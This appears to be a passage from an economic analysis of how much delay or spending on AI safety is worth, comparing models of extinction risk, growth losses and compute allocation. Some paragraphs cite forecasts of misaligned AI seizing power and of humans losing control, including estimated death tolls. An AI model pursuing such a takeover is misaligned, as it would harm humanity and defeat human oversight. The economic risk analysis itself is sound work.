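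Jones compares growth from AI with no growth at all. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, the online summary of this work, adds 2% growth without AI and finds that people should then run the AI for a shorter time. Jones's second model also includes 2% growth without AI, but there people decide once whether to adopt AI permanently, and the whole risk comes at the start. They should accept a risk of up to 35% when γ is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3.

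If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the last two figures would not change much, because yearly wellbeing has a ceiling at those values of γ. The acceptable risk would be 7.1% for γ = 2 and 2.6% for γ = 3. At γ = 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer γ above 1.

### If AI also lengthens lives

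The ceiling does not limit the value of extra years of life. Jones considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk of extinction then rises from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3.

Most of this increase comes from the lower death rate, not from growth. In Jones's calculation, the discount rate and the death rate together make each year count 2% less than the year before. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. People would accept a 25% risk of extinction for that alone, since a 75% chance of a future worth a third more has the same expected value as the original future with certainty.

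Jones finds that, with less discounting, people should accept a risk above 90%. In that version, the birth rate stays constant while fewer people die, so the population grows faster for ever. The result therefore depends on valuing additional people as well as longer lives. If the number of births stays fixed and there is no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

The assumption that advanced AI would halve mortality is also much stronger than the one that it would speed up growth. If medicine would have improved almost as much without advanced AI, the exception largely disappears.

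### What a one-year delay has to achieve

Jones's rule tells people when to stop, but most current proposals are for a delay. Suppose again that growth would be 10% with AI and 2% without it, that ρ is 1%, and that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. A one-year delay has the following costs and benefits:

1. After the delay, consumption is about 8% lower in every later year than it would have been.
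2. Under logarithmic utility, this costs 0.08 years of present consumption per year. Discounted at 1% and added up for ever, it comes to about 8 years.
3. Extinction would cost 1,600 years of present consumption, as calculated earlier for 10% growth.
4. The delay therefore pays if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 8/1,600, or 0.5 percentage points.

At γ = 2, the loss from the delay is equivalent to only 0.7 years of present consumption, because most of it comes when people are already rich. The loss from extinction is equivalent to 691 years, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 0.1 percentage points.

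The next table shows how much extinction risk each safety measure would have to eliminate to be worth its cost, under the same assumptions.

| Safety measure | Kind of loss | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of consumption for ten years | Temporary | 0.006% | 0.009% |
| AI one year later | Lasting level loss | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Growth of 9% instead of 10% for ever | Lasting growth loss | 6.3% | 0.13% |

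Under logarithmic utility, the permanent slowdown has to achieve more than twelve times as much as the delay. At γ = 2, the two have to achieve nearly the same amount. This is because when growth is still 9%, people quickly approach the ceiling on yearly wellbeing, and the slowdown delays them only slightly.

A lower rate of pure time preference (ρ) makes a one-year delay easier to justify and a permanent slowdown harder. Under logarithmic utility, when ρ falls from 1% to 0.1%, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify the delay falls from 0.5 percentage points to less than 0.1. The delay lowers consumption by a fixed share, while extinction also destroys the value of all later growth, which matters more when people are patient. The permanent slowdown reduces that later growth too, so the risk it would have to eliminate rises from 6.3% to 9.4%.

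For someone with 40 years left to live, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 1 percentage point at γ = 1, or 0.3 percentage points at γ = 2. That person loses less from extinction than humanity as a whole does, but bears the full early losses from the delay.

A delay must reduce extinction risk by more if AI would save lives. If AI would immediately halve a yearly death rate of 1%, each year of delay adds 0.5 percentage points to everyone's chance of dying. To leave people's own survival prospects no worse, the delay must then cut extinction risk by a further 0.5 points for each year it lasts, whatever γ is. An analyst who gives much weight to future generations would require a smaller reduction, because the deaths caused by delay fall mainly on the present generation, while extinction prevents all later ones.

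A delay can also have value when it doesn't lower the risk. If AI would kill everyone on arrival, postponing it by a year gives people another year of life. At γ = 2, this alone justifies a one-year delay once the probability of extinction exceeds about 11%. Under logarithmic utility, the threshold is about 57%.

Whether a delay passes these tests depends mostly on how people use the extra time. Jones's later study of safety spending starts from an extinction risk of 1%. At that level, a year's delay would have to remove half the risk if γ = 1, but only a tenth if γ = 2. If the risk were much higher, a small proportional reduction would be enough in either case.

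### When the gains from AI are finite

The delay example assumes that AI keeps growth at 10% forever. If growth is instead 10% for twenty years and then returns to 2%, a year's delay makes the twenty years of fast growth start a year later. Consumption is about 8% lower for most of the next two decades, but by year 21 it is back on the path it would have followed without the delay.

The table shows the cut in extinction risk, in percentage points, that would justify a one-year delay. The last row uses the one-off 7% gain from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*.

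| Effect of AI | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth for ever | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10% growth for twenty years, then 2% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 7% more output over ten years | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Under logarithmic utility, making the gains finite removes more than two thirds of the loss from delay. At γ = 2 it changes little, because with 10% growth nearly all the loss occurs in the first twenty years. An economist who expects AI to have modest effects should estimate a very small loss from delay, but may also expect the risk to be small.

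If governments kept extending a one-year delay as new models raised new concerns, people might lose even these finite gains altogether.

### Waiting to use a technology that keeps improving

A government could also let companies develop AI while restricting where they use it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies this choice using a model in which each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back.

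One example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half of the sectors that adopted the technology unable to abandon it. As years pass without a disaster, people lower their estimate of the probability that one is coming, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm.

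Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short wait gives up a smaller share of the total value.

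The result reverses if the damage is small. When the new technology is still worth using after a disaster, faster growth justifies quicker adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. A sector that waits ten years can then adopt the same technology it would have had without waiting, so the wait causes only a temporary loss. A pause in AI research would be different, because it would delay improvements in the technology. Their conclusion that short delays do little harm therefore applies to restrictions on use. It would be weaker if AI companies needed revenue or experience from customers to improve their models.

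People in the model also learn about the danger just by waiting. But if the harms of AI become visible only when it is used, people will learn little by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that limited trials in a few sectors might be worthwhile in that case.

### When slower growth adds to the danger

A delay can increase the risk of extinction if it keeps people in a dangerous period for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a yearly risk δ(A) that depends only on the level of technology A. Humanity's chance of surviving is e^(−X), where

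X = ∫ [δ(A) / Ȧ] dA

and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves X. If crossing a dangerous stretch takes 40 years at a yearly risk of 0.5%, the total risk is 18%. Crossing it in 20 years reduces this to 9.5%.

In this model, stopping growth at a dangerous level eventually makes catastrophe certain, even if the yearly risk is low. A permanent slowdown is less harmful than a complete stop but can still turn a survivable path into a fatal one.

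In this model, people can also trade consumption for safety, and they again spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. If γ is above 1, the yearly risk first rises and then falls towards zero quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving for ever. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

In the simulation, γ is 1.5 and the present risk is about 0.1% a year. Jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival slightly, from 65% to about 65.7%. This means that growth and safety can be compatible.

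Delaying AI is less worthwhile if AI would end other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. If those dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, a year's delay exposes people to another 0.1 percentage points of risk. With 10% growth for ever, the delay would then have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.6 percentage points at γ = 1, or 0.2 at γ = 2, to be worthwhile.

The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from developing a new technology rather than from its continued existence. If each invention carries a fixed risk, as in Jones's model, the total risk is the same at any speed of development. If hurried development makes each invention more dangerous, slowing down reduces the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that better policy can offset some of the extra danger, but not always.

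Their result for technology as a whole also doesn't settle whether to delay AI alone. They give an example in which some protection improves as time passes, independently of other technology. Speeding up the rest of technology can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. Supporters of pacing have something similar in mind when they say safety research needs time to catch up.

In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to choose between faster growth and more safety.

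### Paying for safety with computing power

AI companies use the same chips to develop stronger models, study safety and serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether companies should take computing power for safety research from serving customers or from developing stronger models. Taking it from customers reduces their service for a while but doesn't delay new models, while taking it from development delays every later model.

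Gan takes the main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people lose control of it. Gan reads the example as implying that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that chance to 40%. In a milder case, the risk falls from 25% to 10%.

Even the milder case implies a reduction of 15 percentage points, thirty times the reduction needed to justify a year's delay under logarithmic utility with permanent 10% growth. These judgements are assumptions about how much safety research can achieve, and the case for a pause depends on them. If they were even roughly correct, the dispute over γ would hardly matter.

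In Gan's model, a company can achieve most of the available safety gain without a delay. It can reduce the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, by taking computing power only from customers and using more of it early on. Customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The best policy Gan tested with the same loss to customers also cuts capability research, and it lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

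The cheapest source of additional computing power depends on what happens when development ends. If customers can then use the chips that research no longer needs, they lose a lot from a delay. Slowing research is cheaper if customers could use less than about 64% of all computing power at that point, or if research uses more than about 64% to begin with. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as suggesting that research may exceed that share.

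A permanent cut in research does not necessarily slow growth permanently. If the company halves the share of computing power that goes to research, the final model arrives only 4.1 months later in Gan's equations, because the company's total computing power doubles every six months. Even if progress continued indefinitely, the delay under the same equations would be no more than six months. The cut leaves progress behind by a fixed amount of time, provided that the supply of chips keeps growing at the same rate.

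### Limits on risk, and rivals who may not slow down

Governments could limit the risk directly and accept whatever delay that requires. The AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling on the existential risk that each leading company may create per month, for example 1%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines such a ceiling combined with a 12-month limit on the total delay. Under that limit, development that would take 18 months at full speed has to finish within 30 months.

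It may be impossible to keep both promises, because nobody knows how quickly safety research will progress. If progress is slow, a company can meet the deadline only by breaking the ceiling. If governments enforce the ceiling instead, the delay may never end, and a measure meant to cause a small level loss could cause a lasting growth loss. The ceiling is also not especially strict, since a company that stayed exactly at 1% risk a month for 30 months would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe.

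A company that slows down alone may reduce world growth very little, because its rivals continue. It may also do little for safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* argues that each company considers only its own share of the danger it creates but keeps the full benefit of arriving early. A voluntary promise to slow down therefore achieves little unless it binds every company. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as the technology.

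Companies can sometimes show restraint even while competing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can each change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced company gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high, a company that is ahead of its rival may pause until either the rival or safety research catches up, even if no government enforces the pause. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

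Faster safety research makes companies more likely to slow down, but secrecy works against this. A company that can hide its best models for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Governments might therefore make a slower pace possible by requiring companies to disclose their internal models, without setting a speed limit. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so even companies that slow down voluntarily may go faster than would be best for everyone else.

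## How much the choice changes what is worth spending

A worked example shows how far the assumed path of output after a catastrophe changes a safety budget, and when other inputs matter more.

### One programme and two disasters

In a new calculation, not taken from the studies discussed so far, a hypothetical ten-year safety programme lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. Without a catastrophe, consumption grows by 2% a year. In one version of the catastrophe, consumption drops 20% below its old path and stays there. In the other, consumption is unchanged at first, but its growth falls permanently from 2% to 1% a year.

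The programme breaks even when the spending over ten years equals 0.5% of the total loss:

yearly spending = 0.005 × total loss / 10

The total loss is in years of present consumption, so the result is a share of consumption.

| Preferences | Loss from a 20% lower level | Loss from halved growth | Break-even, lower level | Break-even, halved growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, ρ = 1% | 22 years | 100 years | 1.1% | 5.0% |
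| γ = 2, ρ = 1% | 8.3 years | 16.7 years | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| γ = 1, ρ = 1%, first 40 years only | 7.4 years | 6.2 years | 0.37% | 0.31% |
| γ = 2, ρ = 1%, first 40 years only | 5.8 years | 4.2 years | 0.29% | 0.21% |
| γ = 1, ρ = 0.1% | 223 years | 10,000 years | 11% | 99% |
| γ = 2, ρ = 0.1% | 11.9 years | 43 years | 0.6% | 2.2% |

Under logarithmic utility, damage to growth justifies 4.5 times as much spending as damage to the level. The factor falls to 2 at γ = 2 and to 1.2 at γ = 3.

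The ranking of the two disasters reverses if the analyst counts only the first 40 years. Halved growth takes 22 years to bring consumption 20% below its old path, so it is the milder disaster for the first two decades. Under logarithmic utility, only 6% of the total welfare loss from halved growth falls within 40 years, compared with a third of that from the level effect. The two welfare losses are equal over a horizon of just under 50 years.

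A much lower ρ has the opposite effect. Under the simple formula, with ρ at 0.1% and γ = 1, people should spend five times their consumption every year to prevent halved growth, which is impossible. The 99% in the table accounts for each remaining dollar mattering more as people give up more of their consumption, but no government could act on it. Guivarch and Pottier acknowledge ethical grounds for a very low ρ. Anyone who accepts those grounds and logarithmic utility will find that the possibility of slower growth outweighs everything else about a survivable disaster.

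For simplicity, the example dates the disaster to today, does not discount the spending, and assumes that the programme itself doesn't slow growth. Moving the disaster to the end of the ten years and discounting the spending would lower the break-even figures by about 5% at γ = 1 and 14% at γ = 2, if ρ is 1% and there is no cut-off. The figures for both kinds of damage would fall by the same proportion, so their ratio would not change. The formula is an approximation for small budgets, but the error is still small at 5% of consumption, where the exact answer is 4.9%. The example also includes only one possible catastrophe, and Martin and Pindyck show that judging several catastrophes one at a time can give the wrong answer.

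The assumption that growth never recovers matters more than any of these. If growth stays at 1% for ten years and then returns to 2%, the loss at γ = 1 is 9.5 years of consumption, less than half the loss from the 20% drop. To do as much harm as that drop, growth would have to stay halved for about 25 years at γ = 1, or about 35 years at γ = 2. The historical record of wars and crises includes no clear case of a global slowdown that long.

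Break-even spending is also an upper limit. A government that spends exactly that much leaves people no better off than if it had done nothing, so the best budget is usually lower. Jones makes a similar distinction, starting from what people would pay to remove the risk and subtracting an amount that grows as spending becomes less effective.

Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would cost about 0.2% of US consumption a year for ten years and, on their best estimate, lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Even if it saved no lives and prevented only one of the two economic disasters in the example, its cost would be below the ceiling in every row of the table without a cut-off. With their cautious estimate of 0.1 percentage points, the ceilings are a fifth as high. At γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, the package would then roughly break even if it prevented the level loss and pass easily if it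 prevented the growth loss. At γ = 2 it would fail in both cases. The choice between level and growth therefore changes the decision only when the cost falls between the two ceilings.

### When some catastrophes kill everyone

At γ = 1, with 2% growth and a ρ of 1%, the loss from extinction equals 800 years of present consumption. That is 36 times the level loss and 8 times the loss from halved growth. If a programme prevents some catastrophes that would have killed everyone, those cases can make up most of the expected loss, and the loss from them does not depend on assumptions about survivors' growth.

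Suppose one catastrophe in ten is extinction. The expected loss is then

0.1 × 800 + 0.9 × 22 = 100 years

if the other nine lower the level of consumption, and

0.1 × 800 + 0.9 × 100 = 170 years

if they halve growth. The second figure is 1.7 times the first, instead of 4.5 times. If half of all catastrophes are extinctions, the factor is only 1.1.

The next table gives the factor by which the expected loss rises when survivable disasters halve growth instead of lowering consumption by a fifth.

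| Share of catastrophes that are extinctions | γ = 1, ρ = 1% | γ = 2, ρ = 1% | γ = 1, ρ = 0.1% | γ = 2, ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 2.0 | 45 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 3.6 | 1.6 | 21 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

At γ = 2, even a small chance of extinction makes it almost irrelevant whether the economic damage is to growth or to the level of output. Extinction risk reduces the importance of this distinction much less under logarithmic utility and a ρ of 0.1%, because a permanent slowdown is then more than a third as bad as extinction.

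A smaller factor between the two budgets can still mean a substantial difference in money. With one extinction in ten, γ = 1 and a ρ of 1%, the break-even budget is 5.0% of consumption if survivors suffer a level loss and 8.5% if their growth halves. This 3.5-point gap is nearly as wide as the 3.9-point gap in the example without extinction. Both budgets are now large, so the kind of damage matters less for whether to act, but it could still matter for how much to spend.

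The right share depends on the kind of catastrophe. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AI systems seize power, the chance of human extinction is about 25%, and about half of all people would die on average. Keeping people alive would probably slow such systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, so even a slight concern for human survival might be enough to prevent extinction. The post puts the probability of such concern at about 85%. A reader who replied puts it at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction much more likely. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Nobody has data on any of this, and the Redwood post calls the topic very speculative.

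Many survivable disasters would also cause mass death. Redwood Research expects about 35% of people to die in the cases without extinction. If each victim loses 40 years of life, worth 210 years of consumption at γ = 1, the deaths alone cost about 73 years of consumption per person in the population. That is more than three times the cost of the 20% drop in consumption. With no chance of extinction, counting these deaths reduces the factor from 4.5 to 1.6. Adding a 25% chance of extinction reduces it further, to about 1.1.

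These figures apply to AI takeover, and most AI disasters would probably be far smaller. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June, the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by then was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Forecasters most often expected the smaller events to come from errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. For a programme aimed at these smaller events, the share of extinctions is close to zero, so the whole factor of 4.5 could apply. But $100 billion is less than 0.1% of a year's world output, so even a large multiple of such a loss may justify only a modest budget.

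### Lowering the probability or limiting the damage

The example compares a small disaster with a large one, since at γ = 1 the loss from halved growth is 4.5 times the loss from a 20% drop in the level of consumption. To isolate the effect of the kind of damage, the two disasters need the same total loss, as in Guivarch and Pottier's test. At γ = 1 and a ρ of 1%, a permanent fall in growth from 2% to 1.78% causes the same loss as the 20% drop, 22 years of consumption. At γ = 2, growth has to fall from 2% to 1.4% to match the 20% drop.

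A programme that makes a catastrophe 0.5 percentage points less likely prevents, on average, 0.5% of the loss the catastrophe would cause. If the two disasters would cause the same total loss, the programme is worth 1.1% of consumption against either one at γ = 1. An analyst who has estimated the total loss therefore doesn't need to know the timing of the damage to value this kind of spending.

Shulman and Thornley use the same reasoning for smaller pandemics. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and conclude that lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. The calculation works without knowing when the $16 trillion was lost, as long as the figure includes any income still missing decades later.

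The social cost of carbon is different because one more tonne of carbon dioxide makes warming slightly worse instead of making a single disaster more likely. The value of avoiding that tonne depends on the years in which it would have added to the damage. This is why Guivarch and Pottier could hold the total loss equal and still get different carbon costs for damage to output and damage to growth.

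Some AI safety spending limits the damage from a disaster instead of preventing it. Governments could stockpile food and spare electrical transformers, keep offline copies of technical knowledge, or build refuges for survivors. The next table compares three programmes when each of the two disasters costs 22 years of consumption and has a 5% probability. It uses the same approximate formula, with γ = 1 and ρ = 1%.

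| What ten years of spending achieves | Break-even, 20% lower level | Break-even, growth of 1.78% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the probability by 0.5 points | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Makes up all lost consumption for the first ten years after the disaster | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| Returns consumption to its old path after 30 years | 8.3% | 10.7% |

Emergency supplies are worth about 20 times as much against the level loss as against the growth loss, because slower growth does almost no harm in the first ten years. A full recovery after 30 years is worth more against the growth loss, because 96% of that loss would have come after year 30, compared with 74% of the level loss.

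The last row assumes that consumption catches up completely. If the programme only brings growth back to 2% and the lost consumption never returns, it prevents 74% of the growth loss and is worth 8.3%. Recovery plans therefore need to specify whether they would restore the old growth rate or the old consumption path.

A programme that limits the damage from a disaster helps only if the disaster happens, so its value doubles if the chance is 10% instead of 5%. The value of lowering the probability by 0.5 percentage points is the same in both cases.

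### Uncertain risks and uncertain remedies

The next table compares the effect of choosing between level and growth damage with the effects of other inputs. The ranges come from different kinds of disagreement and aren't confidence intervals, so only large differences between the factors mean much.

| Uncertain input | Low | High | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level or growth damage, nobody dies (γ = 1) | 22 years | 100 years | 4.5 |
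| Level or growth damage, one extinction in ten (γ = 1) | 100 years | 170 years | 1.7 |
| Curvature γ of 2 or 1, for halved growth | 17 years | 100 years | 6 |
| ρ of 1% or 0.1%, for the level loss (γ = 1) | 22 years | 223 years | 10 |
| Risk of AI catastrophe by 2100, slow or rapid AI progress | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, sceptics or concerned forecasters | 0.12% | 20% | 170 |
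| Effect of Shulman and Thornley's package, cautious or best estimate | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 5 |
| Effect of $400 billion, Jones's model or Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate | under 0.005 points | 0.1 points | over 20 |

The fifth row uses the median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute survey. The gap between slow and rapid progress is wider in the near term, with forecasts of 0.08% and 1% by 2030. These gaps are between scenarios for the same typical expert, and experts also disagree with one another, so the overall uncertainty is larger.

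The factor of 170 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an April and May 2023 study of 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed strongly, so the factor exaggerates the spread among experts in general. It still indicates roughly how far apart two careful government advisers might be.

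Disagreement about the risk affects the budget mainly when spending removes a proportion of the risk. At a ρ of 1% and γ = 1, a programme that removes a tenth of the risk of a level loss is worth 4.5% of consumption a year if the risk is 20%, but less than 0.03% if it is 0.12%. Assuming damage to growth instead would raise both figures 4.5-fold, so the budget at the lower risk would still be tiny compared with the budget at the higher risk.

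Estimates of effectiveness vary even more than the table shows. The reductions of 11 and 24 percentage points in Gan's two scenarios are 22 and 48 times the 0.5 points in the example. Break-even spending would rise by the same factors if the simple formula still held for such large amounts.

The main scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that a company devoting all its computing power to safety could halve the danger every 2.9 months. At that rate, it would need about 17 months to bring its final model within the proposed limit on monthly risk. If safety research were half as productive, the company would need about 34 months and miss the 30-month deadline. Nobody has measured which rate of progress is closer to the truth.

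With Jones's baseline inputs and consistent units, the first dollar of safety spending pays for itself only if a catastrophe would cost more than about 290 years of consumption. The two economic disasters would cost 22 and 100 years, so the best budget is zero in both cases. If half of catastrophes are extinctions, the expected losses are 411 and 450 years, and some spending is worthwhile in both cases. With these mixes of disasters, the kind of economic damage does not change whether any spending is worthwhile.

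Better evidence about how well safety spending works would therefore usually improve a budget more than better evidence about growth after disasters. The main exceptions are budgets for programmes that help survivors recover, and analyses that combine logarithmic utility with a very low ρ.

### Averaging when the kind of damage is unknown

An analyst who does not know how an economy would fare after a catastrophe can still set a budget, by giving each outcome a probability and averaging the losses. Suppose consumption first falls by a fifth. There might be a 40% chance that it recovers steadily over ten years, a 50% chance that it stays a fifth lower, and a 10% chance of damage as bad as halved growth. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, the expected loss is

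0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 22 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 22 years

which justifies spending about 1.1% of consumption a year. These probabilities are illustrative. Slower growth accounts for almost half of the expected loss although it has only a one-in-ten chance. At γ = 2 it accounts for about a quarter, and the budget falls to 0.3%. At γ = 1 and a ρ of 0.1%, it accounts for 90%, so the budget depends almost entirely on the probability that the analyst gives to the least-studied outcome.

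Analysts should average the losses rather than the growth rates that cause them. If a disaster is equally likely to leave growth at 2% or to end it, average growth is 1%. But at γ = 2 the expected loss is 33 years, twice the 17 years lost if growth were certain to fall to 1%. Ending growth is four times as bad as halving it, because people stay much poorer and each lost unit of consumption matters more. Under logarithmic utility, averaging losses and averaging growth rates both give 100 years.

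A disaster can damage both output and growth, and Guivarch and Pottier think climate change probably does. In the example, a 20% drop together with halved growth causes a loss of 122 years at γ = 1, which equals the sum of the two separate losses. At γ = 2 the combined loss is 29 years, while the separate losses add up to 25, because slower growth hurts people more when they are already poorer.

Averaging works less well for ρ and γ because they partly express how much people care about the future and about inequality between richer and poorer generations. More data about disasters would not settle those questions. Reporting a separate budget for each set of preferences, as in the break-even table, lets readers see how much of the result comes from a value judgement.

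The probabilities should also describe the disasters that the spending would prevent, which may differ from disasters in general. A programme of software audits might prevent many brief blackouts but no collapse of research. If all of its 0.5-point reduction came from disasters with a ten-year recovery, it would be worth only about 0.05% of consumption a year, not the 1.1% that the average implies. Likewise, the value of a programme that prevents only survivable accidents should not include the 800 years that would be lost to extinction.
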